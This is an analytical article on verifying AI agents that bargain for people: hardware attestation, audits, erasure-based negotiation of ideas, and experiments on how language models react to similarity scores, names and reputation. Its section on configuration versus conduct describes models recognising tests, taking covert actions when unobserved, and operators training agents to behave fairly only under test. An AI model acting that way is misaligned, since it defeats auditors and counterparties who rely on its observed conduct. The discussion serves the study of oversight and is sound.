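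A prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It was given 500 questions for each of three standard tests. On the general knowledge test, it answered 51.4 per cent correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. The compressed model produced toxic text in 2.4 per cent of cases and the uncompressed one in 2.6 per cent.

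The prototype was slow and expensive because Nitro Enclaves had to run the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 202 on the GPU, so a reply of 100 tokens would take almost a minute. Schnabl and colleagues say it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU and about twice as much as an ordinary processor without a TEE. But they list prices for 100,000 tokens of $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and 12 cents on the GPU, which would make the TEE about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEEs could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

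Compared with proof-of-guardrail, this system gives a relying party direct evidence about the model, but an operator that changes its model has to repeat the audit. Jin and colleagues argue that proof-of-guardrail is more flexible, because a developer can adopt a filter that others have already tested. The audit applies only to what the auditor tested. The score of a model tested by itself doesn't necessarily hold for an agent that gives the model aggressive instructions and access to a payment account. An audit of the whole agent would have to include its instructions and tools.

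### The gap between configuration and conduct

Even if an auditor tests the whole agent and attestation proves that the same agent is now bargaining with the restaurant, the restaurant can't be sure how it will behave. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a credential that verifies an agent's makeup can't guarantee its behavior. A negotiation also keeps producing new inputs, since each message depends on the one before.

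An agent can get a perfect score on a test and still cheat in real deals. An agent that cheats in 0.6 per cent of bargaining situations has about a one in 20 chance of completing a 500-situation test without cheating, because 0.994 multiplied by itself 500 times is about 0.05. Over 10,000 real deals, that agent would cheat about 60 times. A longer test would be more likely to catch it, unless it cheats only in situations that the test leaves out.

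The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites a study in which such reasoning had little effect on the answers of openly available models, so the size of the problem probably depends on the model and the task.

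Auditors may not notice when a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues report results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two versions of Claude after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5 per cent. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a special symbol to its answers when it recognised a test, but none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

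*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Attestation can't correct for this, because the agent is the same program in the test and in the market. An operator could produce the difference deliberately by instructing its agent to bargain fairly whenever a situation looks like a test. The instructions would have the same hash in both places, and every signature would be valid. An auditor who could read the instructions would catch this, but the operator could instead train the habit into the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read instructions.

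A system could also attest to what an agent does instead of what it is. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system called AEGIS for agents that work on shared supercomputers. It checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job, and attests to the result. A similar system for commerce might show that an agent had stayed within its budget or contacted only approved suppliers, but, like an escrow service, it would usually miss a lie about a price limit.

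### Trust in chip makers and cloud companies

Attestation reduces the need to trust an agent's operator by relying on other parties, who differ between the four systems.

| System | What a valid proof establishes | Whom the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | A reply went through a particular public filter | The TEE's maker and any outside companies that run the models |
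| ATI | An agent's reported configuration matches the one its organisation approved | The agent's own organisation and the machine it runs on |
| VET with Web Proofs | A message contains a genuine answer from a named model provider | The notary and the model provider |
| Attestable audits | An answer came from a model with a particular audit score | The TEE's maker and whoever designed the audit |

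In the experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both made the TEE and ran the servers. If Amazon's signing keys leaked or Amazon misused them, someone could produce a valid attestation for a program that had never run. Jin and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the operator already relies on Amazon to host its agent. That is true of the operator, but the restaurant in the earlier example may have no relationship with Amazon. A shop that competes with Amazon's marketplace might also prefer evidence from someone else.

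Chip makers have strong reasons to be honest, since one proven forgery would damage a large business. Mistakes are probably a greater danger than fraud. Security researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in TEEs that let attackers read protected data or interfere with protected programs. Attestation covers the TEE's basic software as well as the program, so relying parties can reject versions with known flaws, but they have to keep their lists of accepted versions current.

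Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose which one to trust. A forger would then have to defeat the TEE that a relying party trusts. However, every TEE would contain the model and the test questions, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both. VET could similarly spread trust by dividing the notary's work among several independent organisations. Alternatively, the notary could run inside a TEE, which made a 32-message conversation about 12 per cent slower in Grigor and colleagues' tests.

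Web Proofs also depend on the model provider. They show that an answer came from the provider's servers, but the proof would still be valid if the provider quietly replaced the model behind the same name. To rule this out, the provider would have to run its model in a TEE and publish the attestations. Grigor and colleagues think this is usually infeasible for large services because it would mean changing the systems that serve the models.

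### Agents on a user's own machine

Some people run agents on their own computers, so no cloud company can read their data or tamper with the agent. This also makes the agent harder for a counterpart to verify, because the user controls the hardware, the software and every report the software produces, and may gain from a false report.

A TEE is designed for this situation, since it protects a program even from the machine's owner. But most language models need a GPU, which TEEs in ordinary processors don't protect. Of the six TEE platforms that Forough and colleagues compare, only the one on Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, protects a GPU's memory. Someone who runs a model on a home computer's graphics card would therefore struggle to prove which model it is. Many phones have TEEs, but these mostly protect small items such as keys, not large models.

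Users can more easily prove which model their agent runs if they run only its control program at home and send requests to a commercial model. Web Proofs were made for an untrusted host, so they work whether the host is a company or the user. A counterpart could confirm that Claude or GPT had written a message, but would have to trust the user about any instructions the proof left out.

The remaining option is to move the agent to a rented TEE. At the price Jin and colleagues paid, running it continuously would cost about $140 a month, plus any charge for the model. Users could reduce the bill by starting the server only when their agent had a deal to make. Even honest users would have no proof to offer if they couldn't pay or refused to give up control of their agent.

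## Negotiation between agents inside attested hardware

Attestation can also cover the place where two agents negotiate. If both run inside the same trusted execution environment (TEE), a short public program can control what leaves it, and each principal can check that program before its agent reveals anything. This is most useful for selling information, which a seller can't take back once a buyer has seen it.

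### The problem of selling an idea

Suppose an inventor offers an investor a cheaper way to make batteries. The investor won't pay without knowing how the method works, but once told, the investor can use it without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this as a paradox in the demand for information. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free.

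Arrow noted that buyers may instead offer what similar information has been worth on average. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains why this can ruin the market. Sellers whose information is better than average leave, which lowers the average and therefore the price, so more sellers leave.

The law only partly protects inventors who disclose their ideas. Arrow pointed out that using an idea reveals some of it, that employees carry ideas to other firms, and that the boundaries of an idea are hard to define. An inventor can ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but then has to notice any misuse, prove it and sue. Many inventors prefer to keep quiet. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many deals never form because entrepreneurs fear imitation.

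### Erasing a failed negotiation

Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents to negotiate inside a TEE that forgets everything if they don't reach a deal. It would work as follows:

1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, the inventor keeps the idea secret.
2. The investor gives its agent a budget, which is the most it may pay. The inventor gives its own agent the idea.
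3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either declines, the TEE deletes the whole session.

Suppose the battery idea is worth $1 million with the investor's backing and $400,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns $400,000, and the investor earns nothing. A deal would create another $600,000. Under the model's assumption of an even split, the investor pays $700,000 and each side is $300,000 better off. More generally, if an idea is worth *V* with the investor's backing and the inventor could earn a fraction *a* of *V* alone, the price is *V*(1 + *a*)/2.

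The main result in *NDAI Agreements* is that the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price, which both sides prefer to negotiating without the TEE. The result holds if the TEE is secure enough for an idea of that value and each agent faithfully pursues its principal's interests.

This works even if the investor is dishonest and the inventor doesn't know which model the investor's agent uses or what instructions it follows. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an exploiter earns 5 from a restrained counterpart. The TEE removes that outcome, so the two sides can either complete the deal and earn 3 each or walk away with 1 each. The inventor's openness is still conditional, but on where the negotiation takes place rather than on the other agent's character.

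Both sides have to verify the program that controls the TEE, which is much easier than verifying an agent. Bottazzi and Park (2026) sketch the program's logic in a few lines of code in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. It runs the negotiation, returns the contract if there is a deal, and otherwise returns nothing. A real version would be longer, but like the wrapper in proof-of-guardrail, it could be public while the agents stayed private.

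An inventor could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues explain that this might not satisfy the buyer, who has to know which properties to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, then discover after paying that it is an elephant. Certificates that list an agent's properties leave a relying party with the same problem. Even the proven statement can reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes.

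Erasure doesn't prevent every kind of exploitation. The inventor's agent could still exaggerate what the idea would earn elsewhere, as the rice seller's agent did with its price limit. The model leaves this out by treating that figure as known to both agents. An investor might also limit its agent's budget to $450,000. The agent then can't pay more, and an inventor whose best alternative is $400,000 has reason to accept. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor could respond by disclosing less or asking to see the budget first.

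Even a failed deal can leak information. An investor could tell its agent to buy the idea unless the battery uses sodium. If the agent walked away, the investor would learn that the battery uses sodium without paying for the idea.

### How secure the hardware has to be

A company that runs a TEE might be tempted to steal a very valuable idea. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that any three out of five, for example, would have to conspire to read it. They estimate that each conspirator would lose a TEE business worth about $7.5 billion if the theft were detected. They put the chance of detection at 4.4 per cent, so stealing an idea worth less than about $1 billion wouldn't be profitable. For a more valuable idea, the inventor would disclose only part of it.

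Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. One is that a conspiracy of three is much easier to detect than three separate breaches. Without it, the same formula gives a limit of about $340 million. The calculation covers only attackers with a TEE business to lose.

Outside attackers are a concern. A research newsletter from Flashbots, a blockchain company where Miller works, lists an attack called TEE.fail, which breaks TEEs through the connection between the processor and memory. To protect against people with physical access to the machine, Stephenson and colleagues recommend "proof of cloud", evidence that a TEE is running on a known cloud provider's hardware.

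### How reliable the agents have to be

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes, by adding random errors to the price that the investor's agent offers. The budget limits how much that agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed split. They show that both sides still do better than they would without the TEE if the errors are moderate.

They also claim that these safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade, but their own calculation doesn't support this. The inventor's agent rejects every underpayment, however small, and underpayments are as likely as overpayments, so half of all deals fail. A more flexible agent would close many of those deals. In the battery example, an offer of $690,000 would still leave the inventor $290,000 better off than no deal.

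A principal may also find it hard to tell how well its agent has done. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on behalf of users, concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its principal faithfully. Erasure makes the problem worse, because the principal can't read the transcript of a failed negotiation to find out what went wrong.

There is some evidence that language models can use temporary access to information. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, simulated a market in which sellers' agents offered passages from 725 research papers. Buyers' agents had questions to answer and a limited budget. They could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the software erased any passage they rejected. Buyers got better answers this way than when their agents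 saw only details such as titles. The researchers controlled every agent's memory, so the experiment does not show whether strangers could enforce the erasure. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a working system that extends this design by letting a buyer's agent consult the market again for help in deciding what to buy.

### Whether agents respond to proof of protection

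The inventor's agent has to reveal the idea when it is safe to do so, but a language model can't detect what hardware it is running on and has to rely on the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models respond to such text. Each model acted for an inventor and answered one message from a buyer's agent asking for the invention's full technical details. In the model's instructions, the researchers described the NDAI arrangement, including the fact that real TEEs aren't perfectly secure, and asked the model to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks.

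Bottazzi and Park compared four conditions:

- They told the model that it was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
- They told it that it was in a TEE but gave it no way to check.
- They told it that it was in a TEE and required it to check the attestation before replying. The check passed.
- They gave it the same instructions, but the check failed.

The experiment covered ten inventions, with five runs of every combination, or 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten models, compared each reply with the invention's confidential details and scored disclosure from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed).

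| Model | Told it is unprotected | Told it is protected | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
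| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **All models** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

On average, telling the models that they were protected raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passed check added only 0.023. An unverified claim therefore had about 86 per cent of the effect of a verified one.

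The models varied widely around this average. Seven disclosed more after a passed check than after the claim alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much. The other three disclosed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing in more than half their runs after a passed check. The instruction to check may itself have made them more cautious, since they didn't receive it in the claim-only condition.

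Comparing a passed check with a failed one avoids this problem, because the instructions were identical. All ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure, so they responded to the result. They also disclosed less after a failed check than when they knew they had no protection, which is sensible because a failed check suggests that someone has lied about the TEE.

These results matter for any system of conditional restraint that leaves the checking to a language model. An exploiter wouldn't need to forge an attestation if it could earn nearly as much trust with a claim it offered no way to check. In this experiment, though, the claim was part of the model's own instructions, which made it more credible than a message from a stranger. Ordinary software could avoid the problem by verifying the attestation and refusing to start the negotiation without a valid one, so that the model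 never has to interpret a missing check.

However, software can't make an agent use the protection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.250 after the check passed, although in theory it should have disclosed everything. GPT-5.2 scored 0.926, but it scored 0.587 even when it knew its messages might leak, so it would have given much of the invention away to an exploiter. An agent suited to NDAI would reveal little without protection and nearly everything with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, scoring 0.484 and 0.456 higher with protection than without.

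Bottazzi and Park simulated the attestations and ran no model in a TEE. They point out that nobody outside a real NDAI negotiation could read the replies to score them. The scores also depend on another model's judgement, and disclosure is an imperfect measure of trust. A good negotiator might reveal an invention in stages, for instance, but each run ended after a single reply. Newer models may respond differently.

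Bottazzi and Park began this work after a disappointing trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and hide their plans. They expected language models to form more alliances when they negotiated under NDAI rules. The models instead formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection. Erasing failed talks may also have contributed, because players couldn't use them to judge whom to trust.

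### Forgetting as a commitment

Schlegel and Sun study forgetting more generally. They imagine a pill that makes someone forget chosen information, and assume that others can see the person take it. The pill is hypothetical, but software can delete text from a language model's context, and a TEE can provide evidence of the deletion. The loss of performance may be modest. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which running a language model on a protected Nvidia graphics chip reduced performance by no more than 7 per cent.

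Deleting information from an agent can restrain it without relying on its later choices. An agent that no longer has a buyer's price limit can't use it in the next deal, even if its principal wants it to. A buyer of information could also require the seller's agent to delete that information, so that the agent couldn't sell it to a competitor. But deletion doesn't stop either agent from misstating its own price limit during the negotiation.

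An agent may also forget for its own benefit. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a shopkeeper who sells the same item to a customer on two consecutive days. Suppose the item is worth the same to the customer each day, with any value from $0 to $10 equally likely. A shopkeeper who remembers the customer charges $3 on the first day. On the second day, the price is $6 if the customer bought the item and $3 if not. Customers who foresee this buy on the first day only if the item is worth at least $6 to them, and the shopkeeper earns $4.50 on average.

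If the shopkeeper forgets the customer overnight, the customer no longer has a reason to hide what they would pay. The best price is then $5 on both days, and the shopkeeper earns $5 on average. But the same figures imply that the customer's average gain falls from $3.25 to $2.50, even though the shopkeeper can no longer use their purchase history.

Forgetting can also strengthen a hard bargainer. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Normally, each side holds out, hoping the other will give in. If the seller can see that the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, the seller can't wear the buyer down and accepts the low offer.

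These results are theoretical and assume that the other side can be sure the forgetting is real. An AI agent might save a buyer's price limit to a database outside the TEE and still prove that the TEE had deleted it.

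## What language models do when told who their counterpart is

Conditional restraint works only if an agent responds sensibly to evidence about its counterpart. An agent might ignore a good certificate or trust a worthless one. Researchers have begun to test how language models respond when told how similar a counterpart is to them, which model it runs on, or what it did in earlier rounds.

### Similarity scores

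As discussed earlier, programs can sometimes cooperate because they know they are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each side earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it earned 0 and the defector earned 3. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, for example 70 per cent. They chose these similarity scores themselves, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions from each model at each score.

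A selfish model could have a reason to base its choice on the score. Suppose it treats a score of 60 per cent as a 60 per cent chance that the other agent will make the same choice as it does, and assumes the other agent will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 1.2 on average, while defecting earns 1. At 40 per cent, cooperating earns only 0.8, so the model should cooperate only when the score is above 50 per cent. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A player that treats the other's choice as already fixed does better by defecting, even against an exact copy of itself.

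The models differed widely:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete at a score between 60 and 80 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent when the score is 80 per cent, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
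| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when they were told only that a similarity score existed and was currently unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the models' written reasons. Self-interest was important throughout, and concern for the two sides' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar players would probably make the same choice. In a version where cooperation benefits the other side more, this reasoning favours cooperation at scores above 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the payoffs. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached a threshold of between 10 and 30 per cent.

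Other results are harder to explain as calculation. When the researchers gave the same scores as percentages of difference instead of similarity, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference. Cooperation also fell in a three-player game, where only Gemini still cooperated at high rates.

Even an accurate similarity score is not evidence of restraint. Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini would correctly score 100 per cent, yet they would always defect. Suppose GPT joins four models that cooperate because of high scores, and each of the five plays every model, including a copy of itself. GPT would average 2.6 per game, and the other four would average 1.6.

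### The data behind the score

A score is useful only if the test behind it is relevant. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the score. One test used the prisoner's dilemma itself. Others covered decision theory, moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions, personality and career interests. In two control conditions, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice on each agent's behalf, and the score measured how often the results matched. The researchers asked the models to think hard about how much the test mattered.

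The models cooperated at about the same rates whichever test the researchers named. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores from coins and dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, yet when the random score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. GPT defected regardless of the score, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it recognised the noise. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score without relevant evidence may be no more than "a persuasive label".

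The choice of test also matters because it determines how high the score is. Kundu and colleagues gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests, calculated how often their answers agreed, and had them play each other with the real scores. Scores from moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. The models rarely agreed on the exam questions, and those scores led to an average payoff of 1.02.

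The researchers then let each model read another's exam answers and reasoning and judge how similar the two models were. The models generally judged themselves much more similar than their answers suggested. The average payoff rose to 1.62, although the agents' conduct had not changed. Whoever chooses the test and scoring method can therefore influence how much trust an agent receives without making it more trustworthy.

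These experiments used fairly cheap models and only ten decisions per condition, so small differences between scores mean little. The models also answered abstract questions about points, and might examine a score more critically if they were spending a principal's money. Kundu and colleagues expect that later models may do so.

### Playing against a named model

A model's name is a cruder signal than a score, but agents are more likely to come across it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how a model plays a 20-round public goods game when it is told that the other player is itself. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. But a player gets back only 0.8 points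 for each point contributed, so each does better in any single round by contributing nothing.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. The instructions described the opponent as another AI agent in half the games and, falsely, as the model itself in the other half. Each model also had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, its own payoff, or neither. The models played 100 games for each pairing of these instructions under each description of the opponent.

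Long and Teplica first reminded the models of their opponent's name in every round and asked them to explain each decision. In a second study, they reworded the instructions, gave the name only at the start and asked for no explanation. In a third, the claim that the models were playing themselves was true. Each model played 50 games against three copies of itself for each combination of instruction and description. The table shows how the claim changed contributions per round when all players had the same instruction.

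| Instruction | False claim, repeated every round | False claim, made once | True claim, four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise collective welfare | 0.4 to 2.8 points less | Between 0.5 less and 0.4 more | More for Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, and at first for Qwen3; no clear change for GPT-4o |
| Neutral | 0.1 to 0.5 points more | Between 0.4 less and 0.3 more | More for Sonnet 4 in the first half; no clear change for the others |
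| Prioritise own payoff | 2.0 to 3.3 points more | Between 0.6 less and 0.5 more | More for Qwen3, less for Llama 4; no clear change for the others |

In the first study, the claim made cooperative models less generous and selfish models more generous. Every model except Llama 4 showed gaps of two to three points in the first round, before the opponent had acted. Long and Teplica suspect that the models considered their opponent's reasoning abilities, but the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves.

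The repeated reminders may have caused some of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned them, and in one game it counted seven reminders and complained of an increasing emphasis on competition. Without the reminders, the effect shrank to 1.3 points or less under every combination of instructions and no longer had a consistent direction. When the claims were true and there were more players, models that prioritised collective welfare mostly contributed more, the opposite of the first result.

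A name therefore had some effect, but the direction of the effect depended on the instructions, the wording and the model. A relying party couldn't predict from these results whether showing its agent a counterpart's name would make the agent fairer or more exploitative. All four models are also old by late-2026 standards. Kundu and colleagues cite a more recent study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its counterpart to reason the same way, rather than on whether the two were the same model.

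### Groups that split along labels

Labels can also divide agents that have no reason to compete. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents a common task. The agents ran on open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from three to five families, such as Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron.

In one task, the group had to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded if at least three quarters of the agents voted for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In the other task, the agents voted to remove members one at a time until a few were left. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained from supporting its own family or lost by being removed.

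The researchers ran each configuration 50 times and changed only what the agents knew about each other's model families. They looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes and measured how closely these clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relationship, and 1 means an exact match.

| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
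| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

The score in the last row compares the clusters with the false names. The clusters matched the agents' real families much less closely, so the agents were following the labels and not some similarity in how the models wrote or reasoned. The agents also followed the labels when Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, which carry no reputation. In one set of removal games with shuffled colours, the match reached 0.95.

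Groups performed worse when family names were visible. They needed 30 per cent more rounds on average and generated 55 per cent more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. In another test, groups answered difficult science questions by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. They were about 10 per cent less likely to answer correctly when names were visible.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and letting only the software that manages the group use them. A business dealing with strangers' agents could similarly have its software check a counterpart's certificate and pass the model only what it needs for the deal. But conditional restraint still requires the model to know whether the counterpart has passed the check, and agents that form camps around the word "teal" might also form them around the word "certified".

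The experiments measured whose votes agents adopted. They don't show whether agents would also treat outsiders unfairly, such as by deceiving or harming them, because nobody in these games could profit by exploiting anyone else. Del Giudice and colleagues also didn't test closed commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5.

### Past conduct and binding agreements

Only one of these studies, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave models direct information about how a counterpart had behaved. *CoopEval* compared several ways of encouraging selfish agents to cooperate. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and ran one, Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is better off if all cooperate. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Kundu and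 colleagues used.

The researchers added one of these mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again after each round with a probability of 80 per cent, and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players met a new counterpart each round and could see its recent actions. In a fuller version, they could also see how its earlier counterparts had behaved toward others.
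- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan was public, and could be to cooperate if everyone delegated and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the group voted on the proposals. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games. Zero means everyone defected, and 100 per cent is what they would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

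| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% |
| Reputation, counterpart's own actions only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Contracts worked best because they changed the payoffs. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. A player that defects against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator earns 2 instead of 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, as with the escrow deposits described earlier.

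The experiment's software carried out every contract automatically and, unlike a real escrow service, always identified who had defected. The gains also varied between models. On the table's scale, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent under contracts and Claude earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous.

They also simulated what would happen if principals gradually switched to the models that earned most. The population achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain with repetition, mediation or contracts, compared with 2 per cent without any mechanism. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

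Reputation, the closest of these mechanisms to a certificate of conduct, did worst. The models usually punished bad behaviour, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a counterpart that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with counterparts that had just cooperated than with those with no history. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because players lack a history only in the first round, and the models may have become more selfish later for other reasons.

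A good record might also fail to help because, in a prisoner's dilemma, it identifies someone who is worth exploiting. A selfish player will cooperate only if it expects later counterparts to see what it did and punish it for defecting, and the models seem to have had trouble with this longer chain of reasoning. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58 per cent of their explanations under reputation. Giving them more history didn't help either, although the difference between the two versions in the table is well within the margin of error.

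A certificate might work better than a record, since an issuer could condense a long history into one clear statement. But it could also work worse, because a model that doesn't reward cooperation shown to it directly may not reward cooperation that a third party vouches for.

### Testing a certificate of conduct

None of these four studies gave a model a certificate of its counterpart's restraint. They show that models respond to scores, names and colours, sometimes strongly and often for poor reasons, but not that models would be restrained toward verified counterparts and cautious with everyone else. An experiment on that question would need to vary whether the counterpart has a certificate, whether the certificate is accurate and whether it is forged.

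An experiment could use the rice deal from the start. A model bargains for a seller whose real limit is $1.00, against a buyer's agent that the researchers control. Some buyers' agents state their limits honestly, and others lie whenever lying would get them a better price. The researchers know both limits, so they can measure restraint directly by how often the seller's agent misstates its own limit and how much money it gains by doing so. They would compare its conduct under the following conditions.

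| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the market has a certificate | Measure how restrained the model is without any evidence |
| Others have certificates, but this buyer doesn't | Find out whether non-holders get worse treatment than before |
| Genuine certificate, honest buyer | Measure the benefit of an accurate certificate |
| Genuine certificate, dishonest buyer | Measure the cost of an issuer's mistake, and whether the model notices the buyer's lies |
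| Forged certificate that fails the check | Find out whether the model acts on the failed check |
| Genuine certificate about something irrelevant | Find out whether any official-looking label has the same effect |

The last condition is essential, given how models responded to coin tosses and colours. If an irrelevant certificate raised restraint as much as a relevant one, the model would be reacting to the label. Another useful control would be a genuine certificate stating that the buyer's agent had failed its test. A model responding to the certificate's content should become more cautious, while one responding only to the label would become less cautious.

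The seller's agent should have the same certificate in half of the deals, because otherwise favouritism toward a fellow holder could look like a response to verified conduct. If the model treats certified buyers better whether or not it has a certificate itself, it is probably responding to the evidence about their conduct. If it does so only when it has one too, it may just be favouring fellow holders.

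The certificate should state that the buyer is restrained only toward sellers that are restrained themselves, and the buyer's agent should have some way to check the seller. A certificate of restraint toward everybody could make the buyer a target, for the same reason that a good record could. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a fine for exploitation, which would turn the deal into an assurance game. A model that exploited certified buyers only when there was no fine would be interpreting the certificate correctly and acting on its incentives.

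Ten deals per condition would be far too few. If a model is restrained about half the time, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 deals per condition. Researchers should test several models, since a result for Gemini may not hold for GPT. They would also have to check whether the models recognise the market as a test.

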